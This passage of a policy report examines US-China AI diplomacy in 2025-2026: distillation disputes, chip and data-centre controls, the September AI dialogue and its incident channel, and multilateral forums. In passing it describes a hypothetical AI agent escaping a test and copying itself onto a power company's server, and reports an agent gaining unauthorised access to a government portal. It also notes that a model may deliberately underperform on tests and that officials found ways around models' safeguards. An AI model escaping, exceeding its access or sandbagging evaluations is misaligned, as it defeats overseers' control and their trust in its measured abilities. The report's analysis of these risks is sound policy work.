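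The US government then took up the companies' complaint. In a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" before the May summit, the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China, and called for companies and agencies to share intelligence. In July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief disputed this claim (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

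Anthropic's figures are specific, but they come from its own logs, which outsiders can't examine. They count requests and don't measure how much those requests improved a model. The volume was large enough to matter, because one stage of R1's training used only about 800,000 examples. But copying can't explain everything, since R1-Zero became good at mathematics through trial and error.

DeepSeek's researchers responded in the *Nature* version of their R1 paper that they had not deliberately trained the base model on another model's outputs, but that some of the web pages it learned from contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible for R1, though it does not address Anthropic's later accusation. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's charge of double standards has some merit, since American companies have trained on other people's writing without asking, but it isn't a denial.

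The dispute matters for safety because a company that copies a model chooses what to copy. If it trains a new model on a million good answers to programming questions, the new model learns to program, but the answers include few refusals because nobody asked for anything harmful. The filters around the original service don't transfer either. The company can add its own safeguards or collect refusals too, but that takes extra work. Among the Chinese models in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's models had, which suggests that a developer's own work matters at least as much as the source of its training data.

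Measures against copying can also make American models harder to examine. OpenAI gave competition as one reason for hiding o1's chain of thought, which outside researchers could have studied for signs of deception.

By July, safety had to share time with copying in the official talks. Asia Times reported that frontier risks and intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Governments can discuss both, but they share an interest in addressing the risks, while one side is accusing the other of copying.

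### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. The initiative's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, states that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity.

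The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity, which a hostile actor could steal or acquire for military or economic advantage. They also agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They proposed five working groups, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists as innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and "SI security and resilience".

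"Security" here mostly means keeping technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands. The last working group could take up dangerous models, but the signatories promised to protect the means of making AI, not the people whom AI might harm. The declaration does not say how governments will carry out these promises. It also does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, though its passages on economic coercion, "non-market" practices and unauthorised technology transfer repeat familiar American complaints about Beijing.

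Chinese officials thought the San Francisco Declaration was aimed at them. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026). The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily was blunter in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accusing the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain "in the name of security".

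### Have the controls given Washington leverage?

Supporters of controls argue that a US technological lead makes Beijing more willing to negotiate, and that Washington can offer access to chips in exchange for safety commitments. The main evidence for this is that the US and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks while the most advanced chips remained off limits to China.

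The events of May show that chip controls and talks can coexist, but not that pressure from the controls led to the talks. Washington had loosened the controls five months earlier by allowing H200 sales, and news of the approved buyers came out during the summit. Mythos had also given both governments a new reason to talk that was unrelated to chips.

The H200 is a poor example of using chip exports as leverage. Washington permitted its export to China in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue, and China then held back from buying. Chinese companies clearly want American computing power, since they rent it abroad, but their government also wants a domestic chip industry. Fudan University reports that Chinese suppliers already had more than 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. A control that hurts Moonshot therefore gives Washington less influence over Beijing than it might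 seem to.

Washington would also have to be willing to bargain over chip controls. During the May summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were "not a major topic". Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July that the Americans would not compromise on them and that the September talks would produce "toothless" clauses on risk. He also expected American policy to harden after the midterm elections. The November rule came 13 days after the vote, but the Megaspeed scandal explains the timing at least as well as the election does.

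The United States could still trade data-centre licences for safety testing. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI talks for the United States, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The people negotiating with Beijing therefore have a say in what they could offer. Because BIS will decide data-centre licences case by case, it could grant one on condition that the Chinese customer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. So far, according to its summary, the rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, but not how those customers test their models.

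### Have the controls made safety look like a pretext?

Critics argue that the controls persuade Beijing that American talk of safety is an excuse for holding China back, and they can cite American officials' actions and statements. BIS justifies the November rule by the danger that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, but the rule restricts customers by nationality, not by how safe their models are. In May Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

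Cai Cuihong's remarks that month are the clearest Chinese statement of the objection, though they are not official policy. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively into" assessment or "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Her warning against overusing AI security as a justification also covered cloud services, which Washington restricted six months later. But in the same article, according to Concordia AI's summary, she supported reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents, model testing and loss of control.

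Official Chinese warnings about loss of control became more detailed in 2026 as the controls continued, which suggests that the controls had not convinced Chinese leaders that the dangers were an American invention. Nor did the data-centre rule stop Xi from meeting Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day it took effect. The three leaders promised talks on nuclear risks in their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), but it does not mention AI, so the summit is not evidence of progress on AI safety.

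Washington has also restricted an American company on safety grounds. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, days after their release, reportedly because officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic lost customers in allied countries as a result, so rivalry with China can't be the only motive. From Beijing's perspective, though, this was another American technology that foreigners could suddenly lose access to.

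The evidence therefore fits a narrower version of the critics' argument. The controls have given Beijing reason to distrust safety measures that Americans run, but they have not persuaded it that AI is safe. In the most concrete case, Washington required H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing, which the Chinese side saw as a chance for someone to install a backdoor. A safety agreement that relied on American-designed checks inside Chinese data centres would probably meet the same objection.

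## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed in matching public statements to hold a government dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. They had held the first session of the dialogue a few days earlier. As of mid-November, they had not published rules for the channel. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in September to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the statements nor the agreement Bessent describes limits what developers in either country may build.

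### From no talks to a first session

The two governments held no official talks devoted to AI in 2025. The dialogue that began in Geneva under Biden did not continue after Trump took office. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, many people expected Trump to restart it, but his administration showed little enthusiasm and negotiated mainly over chips and computing power.

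Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed during the visit to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Washington had still not issued a matching statement by June, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, an American think tank.

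China announced an agreement in May, and American officials confirmed the plan in interviews with different degrees of enthusiasm. Bessent said "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he described an agreement as a possibility. He said they had discussed it, but that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". He added that "we want to have some guardrails".

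The May summit also produced a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, pointed out that this excluded AI, advanced chips and military technology. AI talks would need a separate arrangement, even if the same people ran both.

By July, Bessent was due to lead the American delegation in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The exact dates, participants and agenda were still open, according to Quartz (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, set a condition for any "substantive" discussion: the United States first had to prove that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The talks went ahead three weeks later, although the United States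 had no such federal rules. Either Beijing had not adopted the condition, or it did not regard the first session as substantive.

Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned talks as the first official US-China talks exclusively about AI in Trump's second term. The two sides held them in the United States on the weekend before the summit, during their eighth round of trade consultations. The Chinese account, published on 21 September in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

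Three days later a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the session the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. That description is consistent with the earlier Geneva meeting, because diplomats and security officials ran that one. As summarized in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesperson listed several trade results, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but said only that the AI dialogue had taken place.

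More is known about what the Americans wanted. They proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that Bessent focused on the channel that weekend.

### The September texts

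Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list.

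These are separate announcements, not a document that both governments signed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which correspond almost word for word:

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
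| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The English text of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" even in the name of the dialogue.

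The choice of term makes no practical difference as long as "SI" means AI in general, as it does in the American chip rule of November. It could matter if someone later used "SI" in its older sense of AI that far surpasses people. A channel for "SI incidents" might then exclude an accident with an ordinary model that a channel for "AI incidents" would cover. The negotiators could prevent this by defining the term in one sentence.

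The difference between the American "by" and the Chinese "in" mattered for only a few weeks and has had no effect since the end of November. A meeting in October would have met only the American wording, while one in the second half of November would have met the Chinese wording and, on the usual reading, the American one too.

More importantly, the dialogue's purpose in both texts is to exchange views, which commits neither government to negotiate rules, reveal test results or hold back a model. In both, the two countries agreed to establish the channel, so it did not yet exist. Neither passage defines an incident.

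The AI item is also less concrete than another item in the Chinese statement, which says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The AI item doesn't mention a memorandum, in which officials could write down procedures.

Public remarks suggest that Beijing was warmer toward the dialogue than Washington. Xi told Trump that week that they could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He also said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China. His adviser Michael Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. On 28 September, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express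 Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by Fortune, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole and called the Chinese statement "light on details". It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" through working-level contacts. Both assessments are fair, because the September agreement is thin but is also the first AI agreement of Trump's second term that both governments have put in writing.

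### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. He said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue's purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

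He named two subjects that are not in the September texts. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The same report notes that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

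Bessent said Washington expected to discuss testing models before release, a more specific subject than "risks and benefits", but he did not announce a joint testing programme. He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

The two governments could still benefit from sharing how they test models, without either giving up much. For example, they could tell each other how many attempts they allow a model at a simulated cyberattack, and whether they leave its filters on. Each could then better understand the other's published results. Giving each other access to models would be much harder. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis reports that Chinese researchers consider such access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, while people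 in Washington can easily take the request as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The officials' session promised for November was still due on the 17th, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether that session took place or what it produced. The presidents' meeting would not by itself have replaced it, since someone still had to work out how the channel would operate.

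### The claim about military decisions

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a principle for military AI. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

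The agreement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in 2024 has better support, because both governments published the same sentence about it. Press reports of the new principle rely on Bessent. The Chinese list from September has no item on military AI, and the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI. The presidents could still have agreed on the principle in conversation, but without the same wording in a Chinese account of the meeting, it is one government's description of what both leaders accepted.

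The principle, if China confirms it, would cover far more than the 2024 sentence, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a target for a drone, launching a cyberattack on an enemy's power grid or firing on an approaching aircraft.

It may also demand less in each case. The 2024 sentence required human "control", whereas Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". If a ship's gun uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles within seconds, the officer who switched it on is involved in a broad sense but does not control any particular shot. Allowing this would change little about how such weapons work, but requiring a person to approve every shot might make the gun fire too late. The two militaries would have to say which meaning they accept before anyone could tell whether they were following the principle.

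### One alert through the channel

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the planned incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The two governments would still have to settle a lot before it could work like one. Suppose, for example, that on a Friday night a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and copies itself onto a server at an American power company.

1. **The Chinese company notices.** The September texts concern contact between the governments. They don't oblige a company to tell its own government about an escape, so the channel depends on each country's domestic reporting rules.
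2. **Officials in Beijing decide whether this is an incident.** Washington's original proposal was for threats to national security, and Bessent later spoke of "serious" incidents. The agreed texts refer only to incidents involving AI or SI. One copied program that has done no damage might qualify under the broad wording and not under the narrow.
3. **Someone sends a warning.** EconoTimes notes that public statements don't identify who would staff the channel. On the Chinese side, it could be the trade officials who negotiated it, the internet regulator or a security ministry. If the office keeps business hours, the warning waits until Monday.
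4. **The sender decides what to include.** The power company needs to know how the agent got in. But that information could also show American intelligence which software flaws a Chinese model can exploit.
5. **Washington receives the warning.** Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident with its own models. The public terms do not cover what comes next. The receiver might have to confirm receipt, tell the power company, keep the message secret or delay any retaliation while it checks the facts, or it might have no duty at all.

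The public terms therefore give out at the second step, before anyone has sent a message.

The United States and China have not said publicly whether an incident in a third country involving an American or Chinese AI model would call for an alert. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Beijing might want to know about such an incident in case the next target is Chinese.

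Whether anyone has to use the channel matters even more than who staffs it, because that determines how much a message can prove. Suppose Washington at first thinks it equally likely that the break-in is an accident or a deliberate attack. Suppose also that Beijing would report 80 per cent of real accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the probability of an accident is

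$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

If no warning arrives, the probability falls to 20 per cent.

If reporting were optional and Beijing reported only 30 per cent of real accidents, a warning would raise the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent, and silence would lower it only to about 47. These percentages are invented, but in general a warning is more reassuring when the other side knows that real accidents usually lead to one.

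One drawback of a channel with regular reporting is that silence becomes suspicious. If the Chinese company hid the escape from its own government, Beijing would send nothing, and Washington would have more reason to suspect an attack. The two governments could reduce that danger by requiring companies to report escapes quickly, or by letting the receiving government ask questions through the same channel.

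### Why finance and trade officials lead the talks

Bessent leads the US side because he also leads the trade negotiations that the dialogue grew out of. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis adds that he has a long-standing interest in AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for finance and for trade with the United States, led the Chinese delegation to the September consultations.

This arrangement has advantages. The trade negotiators already meet often. Bessent has Trump's trust and a say in the chip controls, and He Lifeng has influence in the state planning body, which has a growing role in AI policy. Two technical agencies could have had a better-informed conversation, but they could not have committed their governments to anything.

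The cost is that the people in charge don't have staff who test frontier models. The Asia Society's briefing describes this as an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the bodies that know most about testing models lack political power, while the powerful ones lack specialised knowledge. A simplified version looks like this:

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | Treasury | The vice premier responsible for trade |
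| Testing advanced models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Restricting access to models | Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration, through its filing system |

The US Treasury has not traditionally played a large part in AI policy, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate with many other agencies. CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models, but companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, but it was reporting on Chinese models again in July.

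The Energy Department's expertise is more specialised. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows a great deal about hacking, but it would be an awkward participant in early talks with China because it is an intelligence agency that also carries out cyber operations.

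The Chinese negotiators have similar limits. The Commerce Ministry controls exports, but higher-ranking bodies can step in on cases involving strategic technology. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on AI abroad, but it relies on outside experts and cannot direct the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the army. China has no single counterpart to CAISI, since the CnAISDA network doesn't test models itself.

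This gap could affect the exchange on testing that Bessent described. Suppose the two delegations want to define a "serious" incident partly by a model's capabilities, and must decide how well a model has to perform in a simulated cyberattack before its escape triggers an alert. Finance officials can negotiate that threshold, but they cannot easily judge whether a low score means the model is weak, the testers gave it poor tools, or the model deliberately underperformed. The same score could also mean different things in the two countries if CAISI and a Chinese laboratory ran different tests.

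The Asia Society's briefing goes further, calling the bureaucratic gap the main reason the Geneva talks did not last. It argues that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the talks without the necessary technical capacity, which produced "a channel, not a process". This puts too much weight on staffing, since by Singer's account the Americans did bring technical experts, and the new administration showed little interest in resuming the talks.

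A lack of expertise cannot explain everything missing from the incident channel. Defining the incidents requires people who understand what models can do, but deciding who answers a message, at what hours and how soon they must reply takes no knowledge of AI. If those details stay unsettled, the likelier causes are a shortage of time, caution about sharing information or a lack of political will.

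Another drawback of linking AI to trade is that a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks. In September the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, according to Fortune. If a later extension failed, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would also have to rescue the trade relationship.

The Asia Society's briefing predicted these problems in June, before the first session. The choice of delegates could show whether the governments are dealing with them. On the Chinese side, the briefing suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. On the American side, the clearest sign would be a regular place for CAISI's testers, since the briefing says American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

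## What has been agreed among many countries?

Since January 2025, governments have endorsed several broad declarations on AI, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. None of these limits what frontier developers may build. The texts that both the United States and China accepted in this period contain little about frontier risk, and the groups that study it most closely have usually had the full support of only one of the two governments.

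| Forum and date | China | United States | Binding? | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | No | Safety in general terms |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | No | Security through voluntary measures |
| UN scientific panel on AI, appointed February 2026 | Voted for | Voted against | No | Assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy |
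| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first session July 2026 | Supports it | Rejects a UN role in governing AI | No | One of many topics |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition February 2026 | Nominated an expert | Did not back the second edition | No | Its whole subject |
| Network of AI safety institutes, renamed December 2025 | Not a member | Member | No | Compares methods of testing models |
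| REAIM conference on military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | No | Military uses only |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, mandate to November 2026 | Takes part | Takes part | Could lead to a treaty | Weapons only |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), 2026 | Host | Member | No | Security and misuse in general terms |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July 2026 | Founder | Not a member | No stated power over developers | "Coordinated governance" |

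### Limits, thresholds and inspections

No forum in the table has produced a binding limit on frontier development, a shared threshold for danger or a right to inspect labs. Two binding instruments outside the table come closer, but neither is a global agreement on frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company, Chinese or American, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

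The Act also shows how hard it is to choose a threshold that many countries could share. EU regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's figure. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 was too small to change this. Regulators can still designate a model that falls below the line, but a threshold based on computing power alone would have missed R1.

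A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but governments would have to agree on the tests. So far, developers in several countries have promised to apply thresholds for dangerous capabilities only in the Seoul commitments of 2024, which let each company set its own.

### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with representatives of 29 governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. The French hosts moved the emphasis from catastrophic risks to innovation, jobs and the environment. Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its priorities were to narrow the digital divide, keep a few companies from dominating the market, benefit workers and make AI sustainable.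 It lists safety as one of the qualities AI should have, along with openness, transparency and ethics.

The United States and Britain did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American government thought governments were already too keen on regulation, as Vance told the other leaders. The British government said the text did not go far enough on defining global governance or on national security. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits that explanation. Not signing also avoided a disagreement with the new American administration, so Britain may have had more than its stated reason.

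Critics thought the summit did too little about the risks of AI, which had been the focus at Bletchley. Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, voiced similar concerns. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and Zhipu was one of those that missed the deadline. The summit was the natural time for governments to ask which companies had met it, but the signatories only noted the earlier commitments.

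India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, with safe and trusted AI as one of its seven themes. Almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its declaration. That was many more than in Paris, but they agreed to very little. They left safety mainly to voluntary industry measures and technical solutions, and the shared projects they launched, such as a collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, are optional.

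The United States endorsed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, from its delegation, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI, which shows how little the declaration required of anyone. Leading developers separately promised in New Delhi to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both promises are useful, especially for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but neither covers models that might be too dangerous to release. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

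### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence on the capabilities and effects of AI outside the military field. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year to discuss that evidence and their own policies.

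The Assembly laid down how to choose the panel:

1. Experts apply through an open call. More than 2,600 did so for the first panel.
2. The secretary-general recommends 40 of them, balancing regions, sexes and fields of expertise. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
3. The Assembly appoints the 40 for three years. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

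The UN General Assembly approved the panel's first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did many American allies in Europe and Asia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members do not need their governments' approval. Two Chinese experts also sit on it.

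The limit of two members per country suits most countries better than it suits the United States or China, which build almost all frontier models but hold only four of the panel's 40 seats. The limit lets the panel claim to speak for more than the AI powers. But many of the people who know most about the newest models work for a few American and Chinese companies, and the panel cannot require those companies to share unpublished test results.

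Each year the panel must write a summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel presents its findings to the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules either, so it can influence national laws only by persuading governments. Governments exchange experience on subjects including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and the needs of poorer countries, and the chairs summarise the discussion.

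Beijing had wanted both bodies. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that a plan released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, a month before the Assembly acted, called for their early launch. China has an interest in giving the UN a role, since every state has one vote in the Assembly and many developing countries share its complaint about being left out. But the panel is not a Chinese project, since America's closest allies also voted for it.

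### The International AI Safety Report

The fullest international assessment of frontier risk, the International AI Safety Report, comes from outside the UN. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it in 2023, and its first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1. About 100 experts contribute under Yoshua Bengio. An advisory panel comments on the drafts, with members nominated by some 30 countries, including China, and by the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

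Bengio and the writers decide what goes into the report. Governments do not approve the text, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This makes the AI report quicker to produce and harder for any one country to weaken. It also lets China nominate an adviser without accepting any of the findings or committing to anything else. The nomination is evidence that China wants to be involved, and it gives a Chinese specialist a chance to correct mistakes about Chinese models.

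The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and leaves recommendations to others. A yearly report was too slow to keep up with the technology, so two shorter updates followed the first edition in October and November 2025. The second edition came out in February 2026, this time without American backing. It is still the best common reference if officials in Washington and Beijing wanted to discuss the same evidence. The UN panel will partly duplicate it, with a more representative membership but a wider subject that leaves less room for frontier models.

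### The institutes' network and the military talks

Government testing bodies have their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ten members took part, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the US AI Safety Institute did when it became CAISI, but it describes the work fairly well. In joint exercises, members run the same tests on the same models and find out why their results differ. In 2025, for example, they tested AI agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, in order to improve the testing methods rather than rank the models.

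China is not a member, and CnAISDA did not yet exist when the network first met. China's absence matters more than its signature on any of the declarations, because governments are using the network to work out how to interpret test results. In the July 2025 plan, Chinese officials and experts proposed shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing. Indonesia, for example, could then accept a Chinese laboratory's results for a model instead of repeating the tests. But it would first need to know that the laboratory had given the model the same tools and number of attempts as other testers do, which is the kind of knowledge the network's members are producing without China.

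International agreement on military AI has weakened. At the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conference, in The Hague in 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a blueprint that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China did not, although Xi agreed with Biden on the principle of human control two months later. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States did.

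The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the only item in the table that could end in a treaty. They take place under a convention on inhumane weapons to which both countries belong. Negotiators were to work out the elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any participant can block the result. China has favoured a ban but has proposed a narrow definition of the weapons it finds unacceptable. A weapon would meet it only if it were lethal, operated without any human intervention, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and kept evolving by itself. Few armies would want a weapon that no one can switch off, so such a ban would stop very little. Even a much stronger treaty would not cover the general-purpose models that might one day run autonomous weapons.

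### China's own offer

China has also built its own forums around WAIC. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the 2025 conference, contains 13 proposals. Its safety proposals include mutually recognised testing, risk assessments, emergency response, a global framework for sharing threat information, ways to trace misuse, more research on making models interpretable, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. These are more specific than anything in the Paris statement. But Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no one has publicly identified the bodies meant to carry it out.

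A group of scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Shanghai the same week and called for global red lines on how AI behaves, with ways to verify that developers respect them. The Action Plan doesn't include red lines or verification.

At the opening of the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. State media said it would aim to deepen cooperation on innovation, spread the benefits of AI more widely, and coordinate governance. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations met during the conference, and a Chinese vice foreign minister invited them to help design the organisation.

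A year later it opened in Shanghai as WAICO. On 17 July 2026, Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time and gave the keynote speech. Until then, outsiders had seen only summaries of his main speeches on AI, which he gave to the party's leadership behind closed doors. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati says this was the first time he is known to have mentioned a loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the risk for future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that he discussed the risks prominently. Chinese leaders used to leave them to the end or mention them only in passing in a list.

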